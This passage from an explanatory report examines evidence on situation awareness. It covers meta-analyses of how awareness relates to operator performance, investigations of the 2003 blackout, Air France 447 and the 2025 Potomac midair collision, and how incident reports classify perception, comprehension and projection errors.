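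Bakdash and colleagues did not examine Endsley's sensitivity figures in detail, but they suspect a similar problem, because a study again needed only one significant difference to count as a success. If they are right, SAGAT's sensitivity scores are high partly because researchers who test several aspects of awareness usually find a difference in at least one.

### The later meta-analyses

Bakdash and five colleagues published a systematic meta-analysis in 2022, covering 678 correlations from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The mean correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60. An earlier version, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), had found a similar mean, 0.24, from about half as many papers (492 correlations from 38 papers).

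*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis by a different team (Yuan, Zhao and Jia), combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024. It describes the association between awareness and task performance as moderate and positive. The earlier work also found a positive link, but "moderate" is too vague to settle the dispute over its size. Not all of the 265 effect sizes concern performance, because the analysis also covers seven factors that may influence awareness. Of these, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness.

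The best current estimate of the average correlation is therefore about 0.26. Squared, that means differences in awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Endsley's figure of 0.46 would make it 21%.

Percentages of variance can make a useful predictor seem useless. Suppose awareness and performance both follow bell curves, and a plant manager picks the half of the operators with the best awareness scores. With no correlation, 50% of them would also be in the better half for performance. With a correlation of 0.26, 58% would be, and with 0.46, 65% would be. A manager who used the scores to decide which operators could work alone would make many mistakes with either correlation.

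How much a correlation matters depends on what people would use it for, and the same correlation can look more impressive when the outcome is a failure. In the invented run of 100 simulated shifts described earlier, 40% of the operators who were wrong about the time left tripped the plant, against 10% of those who were right. That fourfold difference corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35, which accounts for roughly an eighth of the variance.

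Bakdash and colleagues concluded in 2022 that measures that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories may need revision. The first conclusion is a good reason not to treat a better SAGAT score as proof of a safer plant. But a correlation across people does not measure the effect of changing what they know. If every operator in a control room misreads the valve mode, awareness of the mode cannot predict who does well, but a clear label might still prevent most of the trips. A correlation could also overstate the effect of awareness, because experience could raise both awareness and performance scores.

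### Why the average might be low

Poor measurement is one possible explanation. A noisy awareness test hides part of any real link, and so does a noisy measure of performance. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of awareness score × reliability of performance score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not noise. If, for illustration, reliability were 0.5 for awareness and 0.7 for performance, an observed correlation of 0.26 would imply a true correlation of 0.44. A correction this large is plausible because Moens and colleagues found little evidence that most awareness measures are reliable. For the true correlation to be 0.8, however, both reliabilities would have to be about a third. Noise could therefore make a fairly strong correlation look modest, but probably not a very strong one.

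Different ways of measuring awareness can also disagree. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) describes an augmented-reality study in which 30 people each dealt with two incidents. The researchers classed their awareness as good in 36 of the 60 trials and poor in the other 24. These labels had a correlation of only 0.26 with people's SART ratings of their own awareness, which is no higher than the usual correlation between awareness and performance. Some of the disagreement comes from reducing awareness to two categories, and some from the weaknesses of self-ratings. But better measures would not solve the whole problem, because in the 2022 meta-analysis the mean correlation was about medium or lower for every measure.

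Endsley argues instead that the critics averaged pairs of measures that have no reason to be related. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, were answering de Winter and Eisma, who had argued the year before that the discipline was fading and had cited the critics' work. They say that Bakdash's team failed to consider how different aspects of awareness logically relate to different aspects of performance. They accuse de Winter and Eisma of cherry-picking for ignoring Endsley's review, and repeat its findings that 89% of studies with objective measures predicted performance and that the mean correlation was 0.46. They do not answer the criticism that the review's significance filter selects favourable results.

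The explanation could still be partly right. Averaging in the link between valve knowledge and log-keeping would pull the mean down. But if mismatched pairs were the main reason for the low average, correlations should vary widely within each paper, with relevant pairs high and irrelevant ones near zero. In the critics' data, the standard deviation of true correlations was 0.11 within papers and 0.21 between them, so the variance between papers was more than three times the variance within them. This does not rule the explanation out, because some research teams may have chosen well-matched measures throughout and others badly matched ones. But it suggests that picking the best result from each paper is the wrong way to allow for mismatched pairs.

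A fairer test would have experts who have not seen the results sort all the pairs of measures into those that ought to be related and those that ought not. If Endsley is right, the first group should have a much higher average correlation, even with every non-significant result included.

The realism of the task may explain some of the differences between papers. *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems* is a meta-analysis of 26 eye-tracking studies in simulation-based training. The correlation between gaze and performance averaged about 0.48 when the simulation closely preserved the way people process information in the real task, but only about 0.18 when it did so moderately well. These figures cannot be used to correct the averages for awareness, because where people look is not the same as what they know. But they make it plausible that an undemanding laboratory task weakens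 a link between awareness and performance that exists in real work.

Endsley's own model would also lead us to expect a modest correlation, because it places decisions and actions between awareness and results. Suppose awareness has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of a decision, the decision has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and awareness affects the outcome in no other way. The correlation between awareness and outcome is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An operator who understands the situation may still choose the wrong valve, or choose the right one and find it stuck, and an operator who doesn't understand it may succeed by luck.

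The relationship between awareness and performance may also be curved, as Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found for the accuracy of a team's awareness in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can understate a curved relationship. In the tank example, learning that five minutes remain rather than ten could save the plant, but refining that to five minutes and four seconds would make no difference.

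The remaining possibility is that awareness is a weak construct, a convenient name for several mental processes that together predict little. The pooled results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because noise and the steps between knowing and doing would also produce a low average. The results do show that someone who scores well on awareness cannot be relied on to perform well. Endsley says that awareness makes good performance more likely but does not say by how much, so correlations of 0.26 and 0.46 are both consistent with the theory. Bakdash and colleagues worry that the theory therefore cannot fail a test, particularly if reviewers may discard unfavourable results. A prediction made in advance, such as a correlation of at least 0.4 between two named measures, would make the theory testable.

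### Routine trials and rare emergencies

None of these averages is specific to emergencies. Much of the concern about automation is over the moment when it fails, and awareness may have little effect on results until then. For example, if the controller stops the filling correctly, the plant does not trip, whether or not Tom has been following the level.

Suppose that operators work 2,000 shifts and, in half of them, know how much time is left. The controller fails in 100 shifts, 50 with informed operators and 50 with uninformed ones. Informed operators trip the plant in 5 of their failures and uninformed operators in 20 of theirs, while nobody trips it when the controller works. Among the 100 failures, the correlation between awareness and avoiding a trip is 0.35. Across all 2,000 shifts it is 0.07, which accounts for about 0.5% of the variance. A researcher who saw only the second figure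 might advise the plant to disregard awareness, even though informing the uninformed operators would have prevented 15 of the 25 trips if awareness caused the difference.

Awareness does not necessarily matter more in an emergency. A failure may leave time only for a reflex, or demand a manual skill that the operator has lost. Fear may also stop someone from using what they know. In these cases, the correlation between awareness and performance could be lower than in routine work. The results in the meta-analyses vary widely enough that the correlation in emergencies could be either higher or lower.

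To find out, researchers would have to measure awareness just before a failure that participants did not expect, and then see how well they coped. Each participant can face only one such failure, so a study would need about 90 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26 with a one-tailed test. That is nearly four times as many participants as the typical paper in the critics' data had.

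## Accident investigations in control rooms, cockpits and control towers

Accident investigators study rare, unexpected failures that are hard to stage in experiments. Nobody paused the process before the accident to ask the operators what they knew, so investigators have to infer it from recordings, logs and interviews. Three official investigations, into a blackout, an airliner crash and a midair collision, produced unusually detailed accounts. In each case, the people supervising a system had a false picture of it, for periods ranging from two minutes to an hour and a half. Each case raises the questions of why that picture seemed reasonable at the time and whether the finding of lost awareness led to a remedy that other findings would not have suggested.

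### A control room without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, in the area served by the power company FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives four groups of causes. FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own network, had "inadequate situational awareness" on the day, and had let trees grow too close to its lines. The regional organisations that oversaw the grid failed to give the company effective support.

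Grid operators try to keep the network able to survive the loss of any one line or generator. FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to tell them of equipment failures. The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), could have warned them, because it had a state estimator, software that computes the most likely state of the grid from imperfect measurements. A second program used that estimate to test the effects of a further failure. The alarms and the estimator were both out of use for much of that afternoon.

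| Time | The grid and the computers | What the screens showed | What people believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15–13:07 | A line is out of service, but MISO's model has it running | MISO's estimate does not match the measurements | An analyst corrects the model, forgets to switch automatic runs back on and goes to lunch |
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generator near Cleveland shuts down | Low voltages | FirstEnergy's operators think it is an ordinary hot day |
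| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | No new alarms, and no sign that they have stopped | The operators assume that nothing important has changed |
| 14:27–14:32 | A line shared with a neighbouring company disconnects and reconnects | Nothing at FirstEnergy | When the neighbour calls, FirstEnergy's operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Screens take up to 59 seconds to refresh, and some charts draw flat lines | Computer staff know about the servers but do not tell the operators |
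| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | MISO receives switch signals but its software does not link them to the line | Neither control room knows that the line is out |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree | MISO's alarms show an overload | MISO calls FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | A third major line touches a tree | MISO's analysis is working again | At 15:42, an operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |

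About 24 minutes after the third line failed, another major line disconnected and the failures spread across the region.

FirstEnergy's later analysis suggested that the alarm program had stalled while processing a single event. New data queued behind that event until they overflowed their allotted memory. When the main server failed, the backup took over the alarm program in its stalled state, and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

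Most of the monitoring system was still collecting valid data during this time. An operator who searched the screens page by page could have found the missing lines, but had no apparent reason to search. Normally, an absence of alarms means the grid is healthy. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, so a failed alarm system looked the same as a healthy grid. Bainbridge had warned of this problem twenty years earlier, asking who would notice if the alarms failed.

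The neighbour's call at 14:32 was also easy to dismiss. The line had reconnected within moments, so an operator who checked it would probably have found it in service. As the afternoon went on, the operators' confidence became harder to justify. They learned that remote terminals had failed and that totals on some pages were not updating. FirstEnergy's own field staff, a nuclear power station, MISO and a second regional coordinator called about possible line failures or overloads. It was unlikely that all of these reports were mistaken, though any one of them might have been.

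Recorded calls show much of what the operators believed at the time. An operator's log also has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. If he wrote it at the time, at least one person in the room knew about the failure almost 90 minutes before anyone told the computer staff.

Other people knew much of what the operators did not. The neighbouring company knew that a line had disconnected, the computer staff knew that both servers had failed, and a tree-trimming crew saw the second major line touch a tree. Supporters of distributed awareness could reasonably treat this as a larger version of the control room where Ruth knew the valve mode and Tom did not. In practice, the operators lacked these facts because nobody had made it routine to pass them on.

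#### Would knowing have helped?

A working alarm would have told the operators that the first line was out, but to understand what that meant, they also needed an analysis of what the next failure would do. The Task Force calculated that, just before 15:05, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, but after the first line failed, it no longer could. FirstEnergy did not routinely run such analyses, so working alarms would have improved its operators' perception without necessarily improving their projection.

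They would also have had to act quickly. The industry's rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after a failure, but the second line failed 26 minutes after the first. By the time the third line was overloaded, the only effective response was to cut off power to many customers around Cleveland. The operators had the authority to do that, but it is a drastic step, and even a well-informed operator might have hesitated.

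Trimming the trees would have kept all three lines in service even if nobody had been better informed. The first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, and the second 88%. The finding about trees therefore led to the most direct remedy for this blackout, but that remedy would not have helped a company that lost its alarms on a day when a storm brought down its lines.

The Task Force listed five specific failures at FirstEnergy under the heading "inadequate situational awareness". The company did not routinely analyse possible faults on the grid, had no procedure for telling operators when their tools had stopped working, and had no effective way for computer staff to communicate with operators. It also did not properly test the tools after repairs and had no backup display of the grid. Engineers can fix each of these problems, but the Task Force would not have found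 them by examining only the trees that touched the power lines. It arrived at the remedies by asking why the operators did not know what was happening, and the remedies would be the same under a different heading. ACHR News (2004), a trade publication, summarised the Task Force's broader recommendations as mandatory reliability standards and better training and certification for grid operators.

### Air France 447

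On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later. The French investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. At 02:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the aircraft's computers were receiving conflicting speeds. The automatic engine power control also disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

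One co-pilot took control and raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and slowed down. The airspeed readings became valid again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was close to stalling. From 02:10:51, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it, and the pilot flying mostly kept the nose up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling with its nose raised. It hit the sea at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the first failure.

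The pilots' words show that at least one of them had misunderstood the situation. About two minutes after the disconnection, the pilot flying said he had the impression they were going extremely fast, and he began to extend the air brakes. The pilots did not mention the stall warning, and their silence is harder to interpret. They may not have taken the warning in, or they may have heard it and thought it was false.

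Several cues conflicted. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid and silenced the stall warning. If the pilot then lowered the nose, the correct response, the speed rose and the warning started again. Raising the nose could make it stop. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes directed the pilot to raise the nose. The aircraft had no display of the wing's angle, which would have shown the stall directly. A pilot could also mistake the shaking and noise of a stall for the effects of flying too fast.

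These cues explain the crew's later confusion better than their initial reaction. When the airspeed readings were lost, no instrument indicated a need for such a steep climb. The crew did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to fly at a known nose angle and power setting. The BEA attributed part of the early reaction to surprise and to the pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. This is the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, and understanding the failure accurately might not have made up for it.

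The BEA also examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which the same family of aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Those crews kept control, though some had not applied the procedure either, so the failure could confuse a crew without leading to a crash. An investigator with only the records of Air France 447 might have concluded that the loss of reliable readings made the accident almost inevitable.

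European regulators required airlines to replace probes of that type within months, a remedy that depended only on the finding about ice. After studying what the crew understood, the BEA recommended that regulators review how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds and when flight director bars should reappear. It also recommended that they consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the air. An investigator who wrote only that the crew had failed to recover from a stall would have had little reason to recommend any of this. As in Ohio, the useful step was to work out what the displays would have meant to someone who didn't already know what was wrong.

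### Two aircraft over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

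The helicopter was flying south along the river on a published route. The jet was coming from the south to land on runway 1 when the tower controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, which took it across the helicopter route. One controller was handling both the aeroplanes and the helicopters, jobs that the tower supervisor could choose to split between two controllers.

| Time before the collision | What happened | What people had to go on |
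|---|---|---|
| 10–15 minutes | Traffic reaches ten aircraft | The controller feels "a little overwhelmed" but does not ask for help, because a helicopter then leaves |
| About 2 minutes | He tells the helicopter crew that a jet is circling to runway 33 | Poor radio reception removes the word "circling"; the instructor pilot replies that he has the jet in sight |
| About 90 seconds | The number of aircraft on the controller's frequencies rises to 12 | He expects the helicopter crew to keep clear of the jet |
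| About 20 seconds | A conflict alert is sounding in the tower; he asks whether the crew can see the jet | The alert looks and sounds like any other |
| 19 seconds | The jet's own system warns of nearby traffic | Its crew may look for the traffic but may not manoeuvre on this warning alone |
| 17 seconds | The controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet | Someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks the key words |
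| 6 seconds | The instructor asks the pilot to move left | He thinks the traffic is to the right |

The controller and pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes, or about one every four seconds. Most concerned other traffic, including helicopters to the west and south-west of the airport and an aeroplane that had to take off before the jet crossed its runway.

#### The helicopter crew's picture

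When the instructor said he had the jet in sight, he was probably looking at something else. Five aeroplanes were approaching from the south, 3 to 20 miles away, and appeared as a tight cluster of lights near the horizon. Investigators who looked through night vision goggles from a nearby roof had trouble telling which aeroplane was closest to the bridge the controller had mentioned.

Past arrivals also gave the helicopter crew reason to expect the jet to land on runway 1. Only 5–7% of arrivals from the south had used runway 33 in the previous year, and some army pilots had never encountered one of these on that route. An aeroplane landing on runway 1 would have passed to the helicopter's right. Just before the collision, the instructor asked the pilot to come left and added, "I think that's why he's asking." Like Tom's recorded remark to Ruth, this comment is direct evidence that the instructor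 had a false belief.

The belief was understandable, but he had heard the controller say "runway 33". With time to think, he could have worked out that the jet would cross his path, but he was busy helping the pilot cope with a gusty tailwind and answered almost immediately. According to Homendy, the NTSB attributed the quick reply to a local habit. Crews knew that controllers wanted them to take responsibility for avoiding other aircraft, because this kept traffic moving. One army instructor told investigators that he sometimes confirmed distant traffic before he had seen it. Such replies were common, but the rules required pilots to identify the aircraft first.

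The altimeter probably misled the crew as well. The helicopter collided at about 278 feet, on a route with a 200-foot limit. Small errors within the instruments' specifications could add up to about 100 feet, so the crew probably saw a reading below the limit. Like the operator with the stuck tank gauge, they could have read the instrument correctly and still been wrong about their altitude.

#### What the controller knew

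In its analysis, the NTSB quoted Endsley's 1988 definition and applied its three levels to air traffic control. The investigators argued that extra aircraft and radio calls leave a controller less mental capacity to track traffic, and concluded that combining the two positions had reduced the controller's awareness. Wilson (2026) used the same model in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* to present the human performance findings to the board.

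To establish where the controller's attention was, the investigators used the record of whom he was talking to. They cited research showing that radio calls direct controllers' attention to the aircraft involved. Like a record of eye movements, this evidence is independent of the outcome but shows little about what he understood.

The controller's own account suggests that he understood a good deal by the end. He recalled noticing during his scan that the two aircraft were in conflict, and that the helicopter was much closer to the jet than it should have been. He asked the right crew about the right jet, but he didn't know that they were looking at another aeroplane, and they had already told him otherwise. His experience with many other crews had repeatedly confirmed his expectation that they would avoid the jet.

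NTSB investigators also thought that once the controller had seen the conflict, he should have told both crews where the other aircraft was and ordered a turn, climb or descent. He asked a question instead, which took less mental effort, and they suggested that high workload had left him little capacity for anything else. In Endsley's model, this is a failure of decision or action after awareness has largely returned. "Loss of awareness" better describes the preceding minute and a half, when he did not notice that the aircraft were converging.

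Combining the positions plausibly lowered awareness, but not everyone in the tower agreed that it did. Some controllers said that handling both kinds of traffic gave them a better picture, because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague. Others valued having a second controller watching the traffic. With separate positions, one controller would have had seven aeroplanes and another five helicopters at the busiest moment. The NTSB concluded only that the helicopter crew "might have received" an earlier and more effective warning.

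The supervisor's understanding of the situation was less accurate. He told investigators that there had been no need to split the positions because there was only one helicopter at a time, but the controller had been handling up to five. The supervisor had been working for more than four hours without the breaks that controllers must have. The NTSB attributed his reduced alertness to this and to "complacency", the word that Dekker and Hollnagel used as their main example of a folk model. Mandatory breaks were a possible remedy for the long hours, but the finding of complacency did not suggest any further remedy.

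#### A cause among other causes

The NTSB put the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first in its statement of probable cause, for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to review the route and available safety data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board also blamed the air traffic system for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid one another. It then cited the helicopter crew's failure to do so effectively, followed by "the tower team's loss of situation awareness" and degraded performance. AVweb reported that the board attributed the degraded performance to high workload and the combined positions. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* adds that the Army had failed to make pilots aware of errors in their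 altimeters.

This arrangement answers part of Dekker's objection, because the board named both the people who misunderstood the situation and the organisations that had made such a misunderstanding likely and dangerous. The board was less consistent about whose awareness had failed. Its statement refers to situational awareness only for the tower and describes the helicopter crew as failing to keep their distance, although the evidence that the instructor had a false belief is at least as strong as it is for the controllers. Readers might conclude that only the controllers misunderstood the situation and that the pilots just flew badly.

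After a near miss in 2013, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route, but the FAA did not adopt the idea. If it had, the two aircraft would probably not have collided, even if the instructor had misidentified the same light and the controller had been just as busy. FLYING reported that after the collision the FAA removed the route, restricted helicopter traffic, reduced the number of arrivals and added tower staff.

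Other recommendations addressed information that pilots and controllers could have had. In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) asked for conflict alerts that vary with the severity of the conflict, cockpit warnings that indicate which direction to look, and helicopter routes on the charts that airline pilots use for approaches. The jet's existing equipment alerted its crew about 19 seconds before the collision. The NTSB estimated that a system receiving position broadcasts from other aircraft could have given the first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

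The finding about awareness was most useful in the case of the conflict alert, which made the same sound whether two aircraft were about to collide or were already flying apart. The alert needed changing because the controller had to work out for himself how urgent the situation was. Checking only whether the alert worked would not have revealed this problem, since it sounded and the controller responded about six seconds after it started. By contrast, the limits on arrivals follow from the finding about workload, and would have been worth recommending even without the finding about awareness.

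### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something ended to overestimate how predictable the ending was. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the event had ended, giving different groups different endings, and then asked everyone to estimate how likely each ending had been. People generally gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told was true, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

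Accident investigators know how events ended, so a conflict alert in the last thirty seconds of a control tower transcript stands out to them as the one that preceded a collision, although the controller heard it as one of many. The sound is audible in the background of 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and radar data for the final 18 minutes show five separate alerts. Research cited in the NTSB's analysis estimates that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance. By that estimate, only 13–19% tell a controller something useful, and far fewer precede a collision.

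Hindsight also affects how smaller decisions are judged. When the alert sounded, the assistant controller was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB found that she should have been watching the traffic and could have finished this lower-priority task later. Watching traffic was already one of her main duties before the accident, so the criticism is not purely hindsight. But taking notes was also a routine part of her job, and nobody would have examined those seconds if the aircraft had missed each other.

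Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by reconstructing events in order, using only what each person had seen and heard by that point. Recordings made before the outcome help most, and interviews help less because witnesses have the same bias as investigators and may also worry about blame. The NTSB asked an army pilot to fly the helicopter's path in a simulator with the same weather, and he reported having little attention to spare. This is useful evidence of workload, but he presumably knew which flight he was repeating, so he could not be surprised by the jet.

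Comparing the accident with ordinary days is another good check. The helicopter was above its altitude limit, but this was common. Investigators examined 523 helicopter flights on that section of the route over about 13 months and found that 260 (49%) had exceeded the limit at some point, usually without consequence. The finding shifted attention from a possible lapse by one crew to a limit that pilots could not reliably meet with the altimeters they had.

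### What one accident can establish

A good case report can show in detail how a failure happened. The Ohio investigators traced the operators' false picture from a stalled alarm program, through a backup server that failed to restore it and an incomplete test, to the operators' belief that no alarms meant no problems. Laboratory studies rarely produce such a chain, because researchers have to decide in advance which failures to include. A single case can also disprove a claim that something cannot happen. The 2003 failure showed that engineers cannot safely assume that a backup server will restore a stalled alarm program, or that operators will notice if it doesn't.

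A case report cannot show how often a mechanism operates. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before without a blackout, and other crews had lost their airspeed and landed safely. Investigators start with accidents, so they see few of the occasions when people misunderstood the situation and nothing happened, or when someone corrected the mistake in time. The survey of 523 flights partly fills this gap for altitude, but there is no similar count of instructors who had confirmed the wrong light. Even the altitude figures do not show how much flying too high increases the risk, because they include only one collision.

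Investigators also find it hard to establish what would have happened under different conditions. The Task Force could answer some of these questions by simulation, because electricity follows known physical laws. When its investigators modelled the grid with the missing generator running, the loss of the first line no longer led to dangerous overloads. But simulation could not show whether FirstEnergy's operators would have cut power to part of Cleveland if their alarms had been working.

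It is also uncertain whether a proper safety alert in the last 20 seconds over the Potomac would have saved both aircraft. The NTSB concluded that it could have. But the controller would have had to give a direction, a distance and an instruction to two crews on separate frequencies, one of which was already looking the wrong way. At least one crew would then have had to hear him, believe him and turn in time.

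## Incident collections and interviews: which kinds of awareness error are reported

Researchers have sorted large sets of incident reports by the level at which someone's awareness failed. Their results are the main support for the widespread claim that most awareness errors are failures of perception, meaning that people miss information more often than they misunderstand it or misjudge what will happen next. If the claim is right, designers should focus mostly on making information easier to notice. Most of the figures agree with the claim, but some of the agreement comes from how researchers count errors.

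### Coding a report

Most of these studies use Endsley's list of error types at each level of situation awareness. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, two experts identified the critical action or failure to act in each report. Each expert then decided independently whether poor awareness had led to it and, if so, at which level the error occurred.

Suppose a tank operator sends in this report:

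> The valve went into fast fill at 10:00 and I missed it. At 10:01 the level was 74%. I thought I had eight minutes, so I went to sign for a delivery. The plant tripped at 10:05.

The critical action was leaving the control panel. Poor awareness led to it, because the operator thought he had eight minutes when he had four. The error is harder to assign to a single level, because he missed the change of mode, which is a Level 1 failure to monitor, and then assumed that the old filling rate would continue, which is a Level 3 error.

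The anaesthesia experts recorded only the lowest-level error when several were linked, so they would count this report as a failure of perception. Sandhåland, Oltedal and Eid (2015), in *Situation awareness in bridge operations*, recorded only the error closest in time to the accident, so they could count the same report as a failure of projection. A researcher who recorded every error would count both failures.

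### Aircraft, ships, drilling rigs and hospitals

Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, classified the awareness errors in reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that NASA runs for pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. About three-quarters of the errors were at Level 1. The most common type was a failure to monitor or observe available information.

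Grech, Horberry and Smith (2002) applied a simpler version of the list to merchant ships. They collected 177 public accident reports from eight countries. A maritime expert and a human factors specialist each coded 26 of these by hand, and the researchers used the results to train a text-analysis program. In the hand coding, 71% of human errors involved awareness, and 58.5% of those were failures of perception. These figures come from *Situation Awareness and Maritime Accidents*, an online summary of their paper.

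These percentages appear to rest on the 26 reports, not all 177. The program mostly matched the human coders on shortened versions of the 26 reports it had learned from, with at least 84% of its classifications correct at each level. Only about 48% were correct on the full set, so the larger collection adds little support to the percentages.

Sneddon, Mearns and Flin (2006) studied incidents on offshore drilling rigs. They classed 67% of the 135 cases involving a loss of awareness as failures of perception. Failure to monitor made up more than a quarter of all the errors, according to a summary of the work, Officer of the Watch's *Situation Awareness and Safety in Offshore Drill Crews* (2013). This failure was most often related to distraction and poor vigilance.

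Sandhåland, Oltedal and Eid examined collisions between offshore installations and the vessels that serve them on the Norwegian continental shelf from 2001 to 2011. They had usable reports on 23 of the 27 collisions and found awareness errors in 18. Thirteen were failures of perception, four of comprehension and one of projection.

The anaesthesia study took 200 consecutive reports from a voluntary German scheme, after excluding those that did not concern the care of an individual patient in hospital. The experts found awareness errors in 163 of the 200, with 76 at Level 1, 63 at Level 2 and 24 at Level 3.

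| Setting | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Merchant ships | 58.5% | 32.7% | 8.8% |
| Offshore drilling | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Offshore service vessels | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Anaesthesia and critical care | 47% | 39% | 15% |

Perception errors are the largest category in every set, and projection errors are the smallest. But perception errors are not the majority in every kind of work. In anaesthesia, they account for slightly less than half of the errors, even though the experts' rule for linked errors favoured perception.

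### How well coders agree

The anaesthesia experts initially agreed in 90% of cases on whether there was an awareness error, but in only 67% on its level. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.69 for whether there was an error and 0.48 for its level, which is moderate at best. They resolved their disagreements by reviewing the cases again and discussing any that remained, but another pair might have reached different conclusions.

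One of their cases shows why the level is hard to judge. A nurse told an anaesthetist that a syringe of remifentanil, a strong painkiller, was ready. The syringe held a clear solution without the drug, and the ampoule of remifentanil lay beside it. The anaesthetist used the syringe, and the patient's pulse and blood pressure rose. The experts classed this as a Level 2 error, over-reliance on default values, because the anaesthetist had assumed the syringe was correctly prepared. But they wrote that he had either not perceived the ampoule or not taken account of it. If he never saw it, Level 1 would fit at least as well.

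Sandhåland and colleagues also used two coders, who classified the cases independently. They agreed in most cases and resolved most of the rest by discussion, but needed a third coder for two of the 18. With so few cases, moving two from perception to comprehension would cut the share of perception errors from 72% to 61%.

### Why perception comes out on top

Sneddon's team explained the small number of projection errors by noting that people must perceive and understand a situation before they can project how it will develop. If coders record only the lowest-level error, someone who misses the valve mode is counted only under perception, even if they also predict the level badly. The shares in the table therefore do not show which step people find hardest.

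The anaesthesia figures allow a rough correction. Of the 200 people whose critical actions the experts examined, 76 failed at perception, which leaves 124. Of these, 63 failed at comprehension, which leaves 61, and 24 of those failed at projection. The failure rate at each step is:

- perception: 76/200 = 38%
- comprehension, among those who perceived correctly: 63/124 = 51%
- projection, among those who also understood: 24/61 = 39%

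By this calculation, comprehension failed most often, and projection failed about as often as perception. The calculation assumes that everyone with a higher-level error had succeeded at the levels below, and that the 37 people with no recorded awareness error had succeeded at all three. Nobody can confirm either assumption from the reports. The rates also apply only to reported incidents, and would be much lower in ordinary work.

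The perception category also includes cases in which the information was not available. On one of the Norwegian vessels, a mistake during an adjustment to the control system had swapped forward and astern on the joystick, and nothing on the bridge indicated this, so telling the crew to pay more attention would not have helped. On another, the joystick system could not warn the crew that a thruster was faulty. In a third case, the crew could not make out one leg of the installation in darkness and fog. Excluding these three leaves 10 of the 18 cases (56%) in which the crew missed or misread information that was reasonably easy to get.

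A missed cue is also easier for an investigator to establish than a wrong projection. In three of the Norwegian collisions, the officer tried to steer by hand while the autopilot was on, which is good evidence that he did not know which mode the vessel was in. An officer who watches the distance to a platform but wrongly expects the vessel to stop in time leaves much less evidence of his mistake. Unless somebody asks what he expected, a coder may conclude that he was not watching.

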